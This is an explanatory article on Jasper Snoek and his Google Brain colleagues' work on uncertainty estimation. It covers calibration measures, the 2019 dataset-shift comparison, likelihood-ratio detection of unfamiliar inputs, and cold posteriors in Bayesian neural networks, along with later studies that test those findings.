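# Jasper Snoek's collaborations in Google's reliable deep learning group

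## The people, the group and the measures they used

A neural network that classifies images or text assigns a probability to each possible answer, and users tend to read the highest one as the network's confidence. This can mislead them because networks make some of their mistakes with very high confidence, and the problem gets worse when a network is used on data that differ from its training data. Jasper Snoek, a machine learning researcher at Google, worked on this problem from about 2018 to 2022 with a changing set of colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, then one of the company's deep learning research groups. His recurring co-authors included Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Dustin Tran, Rodolphe Jenatton, Florian Wenzel and Jie Ren.

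### Snoek's route to the problem

Snoek came to work on uncertainty through Bayesian optimization, a way of searching for good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or resources. The algorithm fits a probabilistic model to the trials so far, and the model gives an expected result and a margin of error for each untried setting. The algorithm weighs the two, so it may try a setting because the expected result is good or because the model has little information about it. If the margin of error is too narrow, the search can settle early on a mediocre setting. In 2012 Snoek, Hugo Larochelle and Ryan Adams used this method to choose the settings of machine learning algorithms.

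Jasper Snoek completed a doctorate at the University of Toronto in 2013, held postdoctoral fellowships there and at Harvard, and co-founded Whetlab, a machine learning startup, while at Harvard, according to the first-person Google Research profile *Jasper Snoek*. Twitter bought Whetlab in 2015, and Snoek moved to Twitter that July with the Whetlab colleagues, according to Harvard CRCS's *Postdoc Jasper Snoek joins Twitter* (2015). Snoek then joined Google Brain. The profile still lists Google Brain as the employer, but Google merged that group into Google DeepMind in 2023, and Snoek's Bluesky biography, on an account with posts up to April 2025, reads "Machine learning researcher @ Google Deepmind".

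Snoek published most of his work on prediction confidence and shifted data between 2019 and 2022, according to *Jasper Snoek*, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp. In 2018 he compared Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their weights, on problems where a system must choose between exploring and exploiting. The same year, he published a workshop paper on empirical rigor in machine learning with D. Sculley and two others. Since 2022, Bayesian optimization has again become a prominent topic in his publications, alongside language models, including a paper on hallucinations and how detectable they are.

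Snoek appears to have made no public statement on AI alignment or extinction risk. The safety claim in the group's papers is narrower. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), a comparison of existing methods, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues treat robustness to changed data as necessary for deploying machine learning safely. They argue that trustworthy confidence values would let a system abstain when it is likely to be wrong.

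### Who belonged, and who brought what

The group had a name by 2021, when Tran and Nado presented the work of "The Reliable Deep Learning Team at Google" in *Reliable Deep Learning with Edward2 & Uncertainty Baselines*. Its stated mission was to develop models that "know what they don't know", by which Tran and Nado meant models that are robust to changes in the data and have well-calibrated uncertainty. They don't name a leader, and the papers' author lists and footnotes don't identify Snoek as one.

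Their slides match research tasks to parts of Google. Google Health and the Google Assistant appear under selective prediction, in which a model withholds an answer or passes the case to a person when its confidence is low. Waymo's driverless cars appear under robustness, and YouTube appears under exploration. Tran and Nado reported that several product launches inside Google had used the team's code for experiments, but they did not name the launches or give any results.

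Lakshminarayanan brought deep ensembles, a method he had published with Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell before the collaboration with Snoek. This simple method trains several networks separately from different random starting weights and averages their predicted probabilities. According to Google Research's undated profile, *Balaji Lakshminarayanan*, he moved to Google Brain from DeepMind, then a separate laboratory under the same parent company. He was still at DeepMind when the 2019 papers appeared.

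Tran's specialty was probabilistic programming, in which a researcher writes a statistical model as code and the software handles much of the inference. Tran had built a system of this kind called Edward, according to the biographies in *Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, a joint lecture by Lakshminarayanan, Tran and Snoek. Its successor, Edward2, lets a researcher turn an ordinary network into a Bayesian one by swapping its layers for versions with random weights.

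Jenatton and Wenzel worked on Bayesian inference, and both co-wrote a paper that challenged its standard method. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) found that this method predicts worse than a version that counts the evidence more than once. The group's membership was fluid. Six of the paper's ten authors are listed with an affiliation elsewhere and the note "Work done while at Google", including Sebastian Nowozin, by then at Microsoft Research. Much the same people wrote two more papers that winter, with Jakub Świątkowski as first author on one and Linh Tran on the other.

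Others joined through Google's AI Residency, a research training program. Ren was a resident and the first author of *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which deals with recognizing unfamiliar inputs such as DNA from unknown bacteria. The footnotes list Lakshminarayanan as a mentor but not Snoek, who is also a co-author, so co-authorship alone shouldn't be taken as evidence of supervision.

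Author order is also an unreliable guide. The 2019 comparison lists Yaniv Ovadia first, with a note that Ovadia and Emily Fertig contributed equally, and Snoek last, as one of two corresponding authors. But the dblp entry for the conference version lists Snoek first.

*Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) provides shared code for testing methods. Of its 26 authors, 17 were at Google Brain, six were in Yarin Gal's group at Oxford, and the other three were at Cambridge, Harvard and the University of Texas at Austin. Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani had earlier developed one of the field's least computationally demanding approximations to a Bayesian neural network. The Oxford researchers already had their own benchmark code, and the project merged their work with Google's.

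For five of the junior researchers, the papers and Tran's publication list give this picture:

| Researcher | Research post on the papers | A paper they led | Snoek a co-author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jie Ren | Google AI Resident in 2019, Google Brain by 2021 | *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) | Yes |
| Florian Wenzel | Google Research in 2020, Google Brain in 2021 | *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) | Yes |
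| Marton Havasi | University of Cambridge in 2021 | *Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction* (2021) | Yes |
| Yeming Wen | University of Texas at Austin by 2021 | *BatchEnsemble* (2020) | No |
| Neil Band | University of Oxford in 2021 | *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2021) | No |

Wen wrote BatchEnsemble, a form of ensemble that needs less compute and memory, with Tran and Jimmy Ba. It is the work most easily credited to the wrong people, because Snoek joined later papers that built on it.

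Tran has since left Google. A copy of Tran's personal website describes several years on Google's Gemini models, then a move to Elon Musk's company xAI to lead post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. The newest work on the site is Grok 4.1, from late 2025, so the job is best dated to then. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in March, in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, that SpaceX had just bought xAI after people had gradually left, and that Musk was rebuilding the company.

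### The tutorial and the workshops

Snoek, Tran and Lakshminarayanan also taught the subject together, most fully in a tutorial at the 2020 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in machine learning. *Practical Uncertainty Estimation & Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning* begins with applications such as medical screening and driverless cars, moves on to Bayesian networks and ensembles, and ends with open problems. The presenters amended the statistician's saying that all models are wrong but some are useful, saying that the useful ones are those "that know when they are wrong". On the last slide they thank 25 collaborators by name, a list that probably shows the group's makeup better than any single paper does.

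The workshops on uncertainty and robustness at ICML, another large conference, reached further outside Google. *Call for Papers* (Lakshminarayanan, 2020) lists five organizers for that year: Yixuan Li, Dan Hendrycks, Thomas Dietterich, Snoek and Lakshminarayanan. Hendrycks and Dietterich had built the collection of artificially corrupted images that the group used in its 2019 comparison. The organizers invited papers of up to four pages on topics from anomaly detection to new datasets.

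All five returned in 2021, joined by Nowozin and Silvia Chiappa. Tran gave an invited talk and Gal sat on the panel, according to the program for ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*. The posters included a dissenting one titled "No True State-of-the-Art? OOD Detection Methods are Inconsistent across Datasets".

### Dataset shift, calibration and two scores

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Ovadia and colleagues write the training distribution as p*(x, y), where x is an input and y its correct label, and test on data from some other distribution q(x, y). In the milder case, the inputs change but still belong to known classes, as when a photograph of a cat is blurred. In the harder case, the input fits none of the classes, as when a classifier of handwritten digits is given a photograph of a cat. An out-of-distribution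 (OOD) input is one from a different distribution than the training data. This definition covers both cases, though Ren and colleagues reserve the term for inputs that fit no class.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches observed accuracy. Tran and colleagues use weather forecasting as an example. It should rain on 80% of the days for which a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. If it rains on fewer, the forecaster is overconfident.

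In their example of screening for eye disease, missing a diseased patient carries a penalty of 10 and a false alarm carries a penalty of 1. If the probability of disease is p, the average penalty is 10p for calling the patient healthy and 1 − p for calling the patient diseased. The second is lower whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A clinic could therefore flag everyone above 9%, but only if about 9% of the patients to whom the model gives that probability have the disease.

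Expected calibration error (ECE) puts the mismatch into one number. The evaluator sorts predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

Here |B| is the number of predictions in group B, and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then makes 100 at 60% and gets 55 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05. Each group holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

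The ECE depends on how the predictions are grouped. If 65 of the 60% predictions in the example were right instead, the gaps would be the same size and the ECE would still be 0.125, but the second group would be underconfident. Pooling all 200 predictions would then give an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 67.5%, for an ECE of only 0.075, because the two errors partly cancel.

A bigger weakness of ECE is that a useless model can score perfectly. If three cases in ten are positive, a model that predicts 30% for every case has an ECE of zero, even though its predictions don't distinguish positive cases from negative ones. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge this and say they include ECE because it is popular.

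They also use the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome, divided in their version by the number of classes. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a "proper scoring rule", which means that a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probabilities, so giving the same answer every time no longer earns a perfect score.

If the original 200 predictions involve only two classes, a right answer given at 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 60% confidence, the errors are 0.16 and 0.36. With 70 of 100 predictions right in the 90% group and 55 of 100 in the 60% group, both groups average exactly 0.25, the same as a forecaster who says "50%" every time.

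If the model gives the same answers but lowers its stated confidence to 70% and 55%, its accuracy stays at 62.5%, its ECE drops to zero, and its Brier score improves only to about 0.229. The 0.021 improvement comes from removing the penalty for poor calibration. The remaining score reflects how hard the cases are to predict and how poorly the model separates easy ones from hard ones. The two measures belong together because a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a model is good, and the Brier score responds only weakly to the probabilities of rare events.

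Neither score works on an input that fits no class, because there is no correct label to compare with. For these inputs, Ovadia and colleagues look at the model's confidence and at entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the classes. A ten-class model with no basis for choosing should put about 10% on each. They also plot accuracy against confidence by discarding every prediction below a confidence threshold and measuring what share of the rest are right. When the test data includes inputs that fit no class, any prediction on them that clears the threshold counts as a mistake.

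## What the 2019 studies found about shifted and unfamiliar data

The group's best-known study tested existing methods rather than proposing a new one. Much of the reason is in *Winner's Curse?*, a 2018 workshop paper on empirical rigor in which D. Sculley, Snoek, Ali Rahimi and Alex Wiltschko complained that machine learning researchers were producing results faster than they were raising their standards of evidence. Publication tends to reward new methods that beat old ones, so researchers have good reason to tune their own method carefully but little reason to tune its rivals, and a reported win may reflect only the extra tuning.

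Sculley and his co-authors cited researchers who had rechecked earlier results. One team found that a well-tuned LSTM, a 1997 network design that reads text one step at a time, beat several newer designs at modeling language. Another compared many variants of the GAN, a type of network that generates images, and found that most reached similar scores once each had enough tuning. Sculley and his co-authors asked researchers to tune baselines as thoroughly as the new method, to remove its parts one at a time to see which ones matter, and to break results down by type of case. They also wanted every paper to report at least one setting where the new method does not perform best.

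Ovadia and colleagues, including Sculley, cite such calls for rigor as a model for their 2019 comparison. They had some stake in the outcome because Lakshminarayanan, one of the group, had co-invented deep ensembles, one of the methods they compared. They released their code and all the models' predictions so that outsiders could check the result.

### How the comparison worked

The team trained each network on ordinary data, chose its settings using held-out data of the same kind, and then tested it on increasingly altered data and on unrelated data. Except on ImageNet, they tuned the settings with a Google tool for Bayesian optimization, which searched for those that gave the correct held-out labels the highest likelihood. They used likelihood because, unlike accuracy, it measures the quality of the predicted probabilities.

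The plain network was the baseline. It computes a score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Temperature scaling divides every score by one number, T, before this step. The researcher picks the T that best fits the held-out data. If a network gives two classes scores of 2 and 0, softmax puts 88% on the first class, and a T of 2 lowers that to 73%. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. The same T applies to every input, including unfamiliar ones.

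Dropout switches off random units of a network during training. Gal and Ghahramani's version also does this when the network is in use. The team ran each photograph through the network 128 times, with different units off each time, and averaged the predictions. Variational inference approximates the posterior by learning the center and width of a bell curve for each weight, instead of a single value. It also averages predictions over random draws. Two variants that needed less computation applied dropout or variational inference to the last layer only. The deep ensembles had ten members, so they needed ten times the storage and computation of one network.

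The simplest test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which the team rotated or moved sideways. For photographs, they used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. For text, they trained on ten of the twenty topics in a set of newsgroup posts and used the other ten as shifted data, although those posts fit none of the classes the network knew. The largest dataset held 37 million records of online ads for predicting clicks. The team simulated shift in it by replacing a growing share of the category entries with random ones.

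### What happened as the data shifted

Every method lost accuracy as the shift grew, and the quality of its probabilities fell too. The appendix of the paper gives quartiles over all the corrupted versions of each image dataset:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median ECE | CIFAR-10, upper-quartile ECE | CIFAR-10, median Brier score | ImageNet, median ECE | ImageNet, median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
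| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.726 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.667 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.363 | none | none |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.416 | 0.071 | 0.723 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.431 | 0.106 | 0.766 |

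The paper's formula for the Brier score divides by the number of classes, which would cap scores at 0.2 for CIFAR-10. These scores can't include that division, but they still rank the methods correctly.

Ensembles have the best Brier score on both datasets, and their lead in ECE is largest where the corruption does the most damage. But dropout has a slightly lower median ECE on CIFAR-10 and the lowest ECE on the ad data, at 0.085 against 0.100 for ensembles. On ImageNet, dropout has a worse Brier score than the plain network. The team skipped systematic tuning only on ImageNet, so the settings may explain some of the ranking there.

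Good calibration on ordinary data did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling did well on clean and mildly corrupted images, but its ECE rose steeply under heavier corruption. On the ad data it made predictions worse, with a median Brier score of 0.391, against 0.385 for the untouched network and 0.366 for the ensemble. About a quarter of the records are positive, so always predicting 25% would score about 0.375. At the median level of shift, the untouched network's probabilities were therefore no better than a constant guess.

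Snoek and Nado later summarized the study by Ovadia and colleagues for practitioners and wrote that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data". This is too harsh if the comparison is with the plain network, because temperature scaling cut the median ECE by more than half on CIFAR-10 and by almost a third on ImageNet. The safer reading is that it helps with photographs, though less than ensembles do, and that users can't count on it elsewhere.

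Most of the digit classifiers gave confident answers even when the team showed them letters. In the newsgroup test, only the ensemble was consistently less certain about posts on unknown topics than about posts on known ones. A system needs that difference in certainty to withhold answers on unfamiliar topics.

### The exceptions and the question of size

On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on unaltered digits, but under heavy shift its Brier score was much better than every other method's, mainly because it was less often wrong with high confidence. This advantage did not hold on larger problems. The team had to restrict the method to some of the layers and redesign parts of the network to make it work on CIFAR-10. They could not get it to work on ImageNet, and on the ad data its median Brier score was 0.512, far worse than a constant guess.

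Two of the paper's three reviewers asked why the rankings on MNIST were so different (NeurIPS, 2019). The authors had no firm answer, but they concluded that rankings on MNIST are a poor guide to other datasets. This was a problem because researchers often tested new methods on MNIST first.

Ovadia and colleagues write that both last-layer variants did worse than the plain network on shifted images, but their figures only partly support this. Last-layer variational inference did have slightly worse medians on both image datasets. Last-layer dropout had a worse ECE on CIFAR-10 but a slightly better Brier score, and on ImageNet it beat the plain network on both measures. In the newsgroup test, both variants gave more high-confidence wrong answers than the plain network.

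One of the reviewers also asked whether ensembles do better just because they have many times more parameters. In response, the team doubled the number of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer, in the plain and dropout networks on CIFAR-10. The wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. Doubling the filters makes a network only about four times as large, because each filter also takes twice as many inputs, while a ten-member ensemble is ten times as large. But the team also tried ensembles of different sizes, up to 50 members on CIFAR-10, and found that five members gave most of the gain. Five small networks are not much bigger than one wide one, so size alone looks like a poor explanation, at least on this dataset.

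### Whether the findings still hold

Calibration does not always get worse with shift in newer image models. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older designs with three recent ones on the corrupted ImageNet pictures. The older networks behaved as in 2019. The recent ones were underconfident on ordinary pictures, and their ECE fell as corruption increased because their accuracy dropped closer to their confidence. Temperature scaling removed the initial underconfidence, which had partly offset the drop in accuracy. For one of the recent models, EVA, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.034 at the strongest corruption.

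The case for ensembles has held up better. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models for eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a change of scanner between hospitals. Ensembles of only three models were better calibrated on shifted data than their individual members, whichever correction the researchers used. The best results came from ensembles of models that had started from large pretrained networks. Temperature scaling worked better for single models when the held-out data also included some unrelated pictures of textures. Much of its weakness in 2019 may therefore have come from the data used to choose T, which included nothing unfamiliar.

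An ensemble that takes little compute to train may not be enough, however. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) froze 16 pretrained image networks and trained small classifiers on top to interpret satellite and aerial images. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles of the small classifiers could make up for the damage from simulated cloud and other corruptions. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15% while the models stayed overconfident, so a rule that withheld low-confidence answers let nearly everything through. The members of such an ensemble share the same frozen network and receive the same distorted features. The last-layer methods in 2019 had a similar problem, probably for the same reason.

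### Likelihood ratios and unknown bacteria

All the methods in the comparison start from a classifier, which has to divide its probability among the classes it was trained on. For inputs that fit none of these classes, Ren and colleagues tried generative models in their companion paper, which estimate how probable an entire input is. These models process a DNA sequence letter by letter, or an image pixel by pixel, and predict each element from the ones before it. The sum of the elements' log-probabilities is the input's log-likelihood, which one would expect to be low for unfamiliar inputs.

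Models often assign a high likelihood to unfamiliar inputs. The team trained a model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and then tested it on handwritten digits. They measured the result by AUROC, which here is the chance that the model gives a random clothing picture a higher likelihood than a random digit. Guessing gives 0.5, but the model scored 0.089, so it rated the digit as more probable in about 91% of pairs.

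Digits get higher likelihoods because their images have more black background pixels, which are easy to predict. In DNA, the share of the letters G and C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, has a similar effect. A sequence can get a high likelihood because of this share, even if it contains no pattern typical of the known bacteria.

Ren and colleagues treat each input as a background part and a meaningful part, and assume that the two are independent. The log-likelihood is then the sum of one term for each. To remove the background term, they train a second model of the same design on damaged copies of the training data, in which they have replaced a random share of the elements, usually 10% to 20%. The damage destroys the meaningful patterns and leaves the general statistics mostly intact. The score is the difference between the two models:

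LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

Here p is the first model and p₀ the background model. A low score marks an input as unfamiliar.

In an invented example, each picture has 784 pixels, and both models give every background pixel a log-probability of −0.1. A shirt has 400 background pixels and 384 meaningful ones, to which the first model gives −2 each, for a total of −808. A digit has 650 background pixels and only 134 meaningful ones. The first model predicts these less well, at −4 each, but the total is −601, so the digit looks more probable than the shirt. The background model hasn't learned what shirts or digits look like and gives −4 to every meaningful pixel, for totals of −1,576 for the shirt and −601 for the digit. Subtracting these from the first model's totals leaves 768 for the shirt and 0 for the digit, so the shirt now scores much higher.

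On the real pictures, the ratio raised AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the ratio raised it from 0.095 to 0.930. An ordinary ensemble of five classifiers did about as well on that second test, scoring 0.937, but classifiers need labeled data and the ratio does not.

The bacterial test was closer to a real problem. The team trained on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, used 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 to choose the settings, and tested on 60 discovered later. Each input was a fragment of 250 DNA letters. The plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626, an ensemble of 20 classifiers had 0.695, and the likelihood ratio had 0.755. The likelihood ratio did best of the methods they tried, but at a true positive rate of 80% its false positive rate was still 47%. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution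 Detection in Machine Learning Models*, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2019) acknowledged that this was not accurate enough for real use. Ovadia and colleagues ran their own methods on the same bacteria, with a mixture of known and unknown classes. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

The ratio also depends on a good background model. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objects that the method has two settings to tune, the amount of damage and a penalty on large weights, and that both models must capture the background equally well. Ren and colleagues call the settings easy to tune, but their appendix gives some reason to doubt this. One combination scored 0.958 when the unfamiliar images were digits, but 0.414, worse than guessing, in a reported tuning run with letters.

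Later work supports their diagnosis. According to *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024), this work found that likelihood closely tracks how far a simple algorithm can compress an image. The effect of black backgrounds is then one case of a general tendency for simpler inputs to receive higher likelihoods.

Later work improved only slightly on the bacterial score. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.775 for a pretrained language-model design that measures how far an input lies from the known classes in the network's internal features. But *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) shows that the measure peaked early in training and fell to 0.559 after full training. A corrected version reached 0.720, still below the 2019 ratio's score.

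Language models have since made the background model easier to obtain. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) uses the ratio between the likelihood from a model fine-tuned on a particular kind of text and the likelihood from its base model. The base model has already learned the general statistics of language, so nobody has to train a second model on damaged text. This ratio worked much better with larger models than in an earlier attempt with the small model GPT-2.

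## Bayesian neural networks and cheaper ensembles

Variational inference did badly on the larger datasets in the 2019 comparison. The method only approximates the posterior, so either the approximation was poor or the posterior itself predicted poorly. Researchers had spent years making such approximations more accurate, assuming that the exact posterior would predict well. In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues, including Snoek, tested that assumption.

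### Averaging over a posterior

Ordinary training ends with a single setting of the network's weights, θ. Many other settings fit the training data about as well but disagree on new inputs. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, p(θ), which states how plausible each setting is before any data arrive. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability that a setting gives to the correct training labels. The product, rescaled to add up to 1, is the posterior p(θ|D), where D is the training data. To predict the label y of a new input x, the network averages over the posterior:

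p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Nobody can solve this integral exactly for a real network, so researchers draw a sample of settings from the posterior and average their predictions.

Wenzel and colleagues write the posterior with a temperature, T:

p(θ|D) ∝ exp(−U(θ)/T), where U(θ) = −Σ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ) − log p(θ)

The sum in U runs over the training examples and measures how badly a setting fits their labels. The last term measures how implausible that setting is under the prior. T = 1 gives the standard posterior, and a lower T gives a cold posterior. This temperature is unrelated to the one in temperature scaling.

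Setting T = 0.1 multiplies U by ten, which raises both the likelihood and the prior to the tenth power. The likelihood becomes what it would be if the dataset contained every example ten times. A bell-curve prior becomes a bell curve with a tenth of the variance. If only two settings were possible, with posterior probabilities of 60% and 40%, their odds would go from 1.5 to 1 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the first setting would get 98%.

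If the prior and the likelihood describe the data correctly, T = 1 predicts best on average, so counting the evidence ten times should make predictions worse. An improvement from cooling therefore suggests that the prior, the likelihood or the sampling is wrong.

### The cold posterior test

The team used two ordinary networks. The first, ResNet-20, classified CIFAR-10 photographs. At T = 1 its averaged predictions were 88.2% accurate, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained in the usual way. Accuracy rose clearly once T fell below 0.1, and the averaged predictions were still more accurate than the single network's at T = 0.0001. Lowering T also improved the Brier score and ECE. The second network judged whether IMDB film reviews were positive. Its accuracy was about 82% at T = 1 and highest at temperatures between roughly 0.01 and 0.2.

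A bad sampler could have produced the same pattern. The team's sampler works like ordinary training with random noise added at each step, so it keeps moving among good settings instead of settling on one. It introduces errors by estimating each step from a small batch of examples and by taking steps of finite size. To check for these errors, the team compared statistics of the sampler's motion with their known theoretical range. In an accurate run, 99% of the statistics should fall within that range. The figure was 98.9% for the photograph model and 95.4% for the review model, so the evidence that the sampler was accurate was weaker for the review model.

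The team also built artificial data for which T = 1 had to be best, and cooling gave no benefit there, as expected. On the real data, changing the batch size did not remove the effect. The team's estimate for an infinitely large sample suggested that drawing more samples would not have helped much either.

The remaining possible causes were the prior and the likelihood. A network drawn at random from the standard bell-curve prior puts most of its probability on the same few classes for every photograph, which makes the prior a poor starting belief. But changing the prior's width did not solve the problem. Wenzel and colleagues concluded that the prior was probably at fault, though perhaps not the only cause, and questioned the value of better approximations if the true posterior predicted poorly. They also noted that earlier researchers had often used cold posteriors without drawing attention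 to it, in one case because of a coding mistake.

### Why cooling helps

Adlam, Snoek and Smith offered an explanation within months in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020). Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as two people labeling the same picture differently. It is low in CIFAR-10, whose makers filtered out unclear pictures and checked the labels. Adlam, Snoek and Smith argue that common priors imply much more disagreement than this, so the posterior gives too much weight to networks that do not fit the training labels closely.

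They demonstrated the idea with Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions and describe the behavior of infinitely wide networks before training. When a Gaussian process predicts numbers, its posterior can be computed exactly, so sampling can't affect the results. They generated data with a noise level of 0.1. When they set the model's noise level to 1, a temperature below 1 worked best. The best temperature was 1 when the model had the correct noise level, and above 1 when its noise level was 0.01. A temperature below 1 also helped a Gaussian process classify CIFAR-10, although this test required sampling.

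In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) studied the sampling question with far more computing power. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, calculating every step from the full training set and spreading the work over 512 of Google's AI chips. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. At T = 1, its predictions were more accurate than those of a deep ensemble of 50 networks.

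The main difference from the 2020 setup was data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each picture. Izmailov and colleagues reran the original code with and without it, using two ways of rescaling the signals between layers:

| Rescaling method | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | Yes | 87.46% | 91.12% |
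| Filter response normalization | Yes | 85.47% | 89.63% |
| Batch normalization | No | 86.93% | 85.20% |
| Filter response normalization | No | 84.27% | 80.84% |

Cooling helped only with data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues had seen a hint of this in their appendix, where the benefit shrank to 0.7 percentage points without augmentation or batch normalization. They gave it little weight because the review model used neither and still did better with cooling. But Izmailov and colleagues got 85.5% from the review model without cooling (T = 1), using the code's default settings, which weakens that evidence.

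The effect of data augmentation fits the label-noise explanation. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) shows that the usual way of adding augmented images lowers the model's confidence in the training labels, and that cooling the posterior restores it.

Augmentation is not the only cause, however. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), Noci, Kevin Roth, Sebastian Nowozin and colleagues produced the effect in three separate ways. Roth and Nowozin had also worked on the 2020 paper. With the full datasets and no augmentation, the team found no benefit from cooling on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of house numbers. Cooling helped once they added augmentation. It also helped when they shrank the house-number dataset, and the benefit grew as they went from 32,768 examples to 4,096. The prior enters U only once,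 however many examples there are, so it has more influence on a small dataset. The larger benefit on smaller datasets is therefore good evidence that the prior is part of the problem.

Noci and colleagues' third test examined curation, which means keeping only examples on which labelers agree. If S labelers all choose the same label, the likelihood includes that label's probability S times, which is equivalent to cooling the likelihood to T = 1/S. They used a trained network to simulate the labelers. Cooling helped only when they curated the test set as well as the training set, so curation is a less convincing explanation for the original result.

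Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, identifies underfitting as what these cases have in common. Zhang and three co-authors proved that lowering the temperature reduces the average training loss of the sampled networks, except in the trivial case where the data have no influence. If cooling also reduces the test loss, another distribution over the weights has lower training and test loss, which is how they define underfitting. A wrong prior or likelihood therefore leads to a benefit from cooling only if it makes the model underfit. The proof is sound, but it follows closely from the definition and does not explain why a particular model underfits.

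In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) tested a remedy by replacing the usual prior with one that favors confident predictions on the training inputs. At T = 1, this nearly matched a cold posterior. Widening the ordinary bell-curve prior did not have the same effect. Networks drawn from the wide prior could be very confident without the posterior being very confident.

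In *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, Pitas and Arbel (2023) disagree that cooling simply repairs a wrong prior or likelihood. They used the Laplace approximation, which places a bell curve around one trained network, and found that the network without randomness was nearly always the most accurate. Some randomness could improve calibration, but it reduced accuracy on three of four datasets. They also found that accuracy at a given temperature depended on which trained network they started from, even with the same data and likelihood. Their experiments cover only this approximation, so they don't overturn results from full sampling.

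The evidence favors the explanation that the models underfit because they allow for too much label noise. Augmentation appears to be the main trigger in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and the prior seems to matter more when data are scarce. Accurate sampling at T = 1 can give good predictions, so the 2020 result does not show that Bayesian prediction fails in general.

On shifted data, however, Izmailov and colleagues found that their carefully sampled posterior did poorly. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, it was the worst of the methods they tried, and under heavy corruption it did worse than even a single ordinary network. They attribute this to each sampled network fitting the training data less well than an ordinary one, which averaging makes up for on clean pictures but not on noisy ones. In a smaller test with handwritten digits, cooling closed the gap, so good performance under shift may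 come from departing from the exact posterior.

Work from 2025 and 2026 leaves the problem largely unsettled. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that colder posteriors also did better in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards and begins with very little data. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a reason to question both priors and sampling methods, and cites evidence that the effect depends on the network's design. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) raises another possibility in its title. If a standard approximation spreads its predictions too widely, cooling would also partly correct for that.

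### Deep ensembles and two cheaper designs

A deep ensemble almost entirely avoids the choice of prior and temperature. If one network gives a picture a 95% probability of showing a cat and a second, trained from different starting weights, gives it 35%, the ensemble's prediction is the average, 65%. When the members' predictions are similar, the average stays close to each of them, so confidence falls mainly where they differ.

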